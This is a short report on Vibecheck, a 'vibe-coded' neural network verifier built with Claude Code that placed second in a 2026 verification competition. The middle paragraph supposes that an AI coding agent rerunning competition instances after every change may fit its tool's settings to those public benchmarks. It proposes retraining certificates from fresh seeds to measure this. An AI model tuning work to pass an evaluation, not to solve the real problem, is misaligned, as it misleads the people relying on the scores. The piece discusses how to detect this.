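Vibecheck came second in 2026, with 2,278.6 points to α,β-CROWN's 2,344.0, and had no incorrect results in the regular track. Wehbe and Bak built it with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and call it "vibe-coded", a term for software made mainly by telling an AI system what you want. It combines known techniques with a fast branch-and-bound solver that they describe as "maybe new".

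Its success after only two months of work raises the question of how far developers can fit a tool to public benchmarks. Teams proposed the 2026 benchmarks between April and June and submitted their tools in mid-July, and the competition's online platform returned results to the teams. An agent that can run the competition instances after every change can measure its progress very well, but it may end up with settings that work mainly on those instances. Human developers can do the same. NNV's team, for example, adapts its method to each benchmark, while NeuralSAT's team says that its tool needs no tuning. The organisers aim to reduce tuning in future competitions.

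In Yarbrough and colleagues' Lyapunov experiments, a small test outside the competition, Vibecheck beat α,β-CROWN on two of the systems but ran out of time on another that α,β-CROWN finished. This suggests that Vibecheck can also solve problems from outside the competition, although a handful of problems can't show how much tuning contributed to its competition score. Controller benchmarks could test the effect of tuning directly, because their networks are small and often quick to train. Once the teams have submitted their tools, the organisers could retrain the same certificates from new random seeds and use those for the final ranking.
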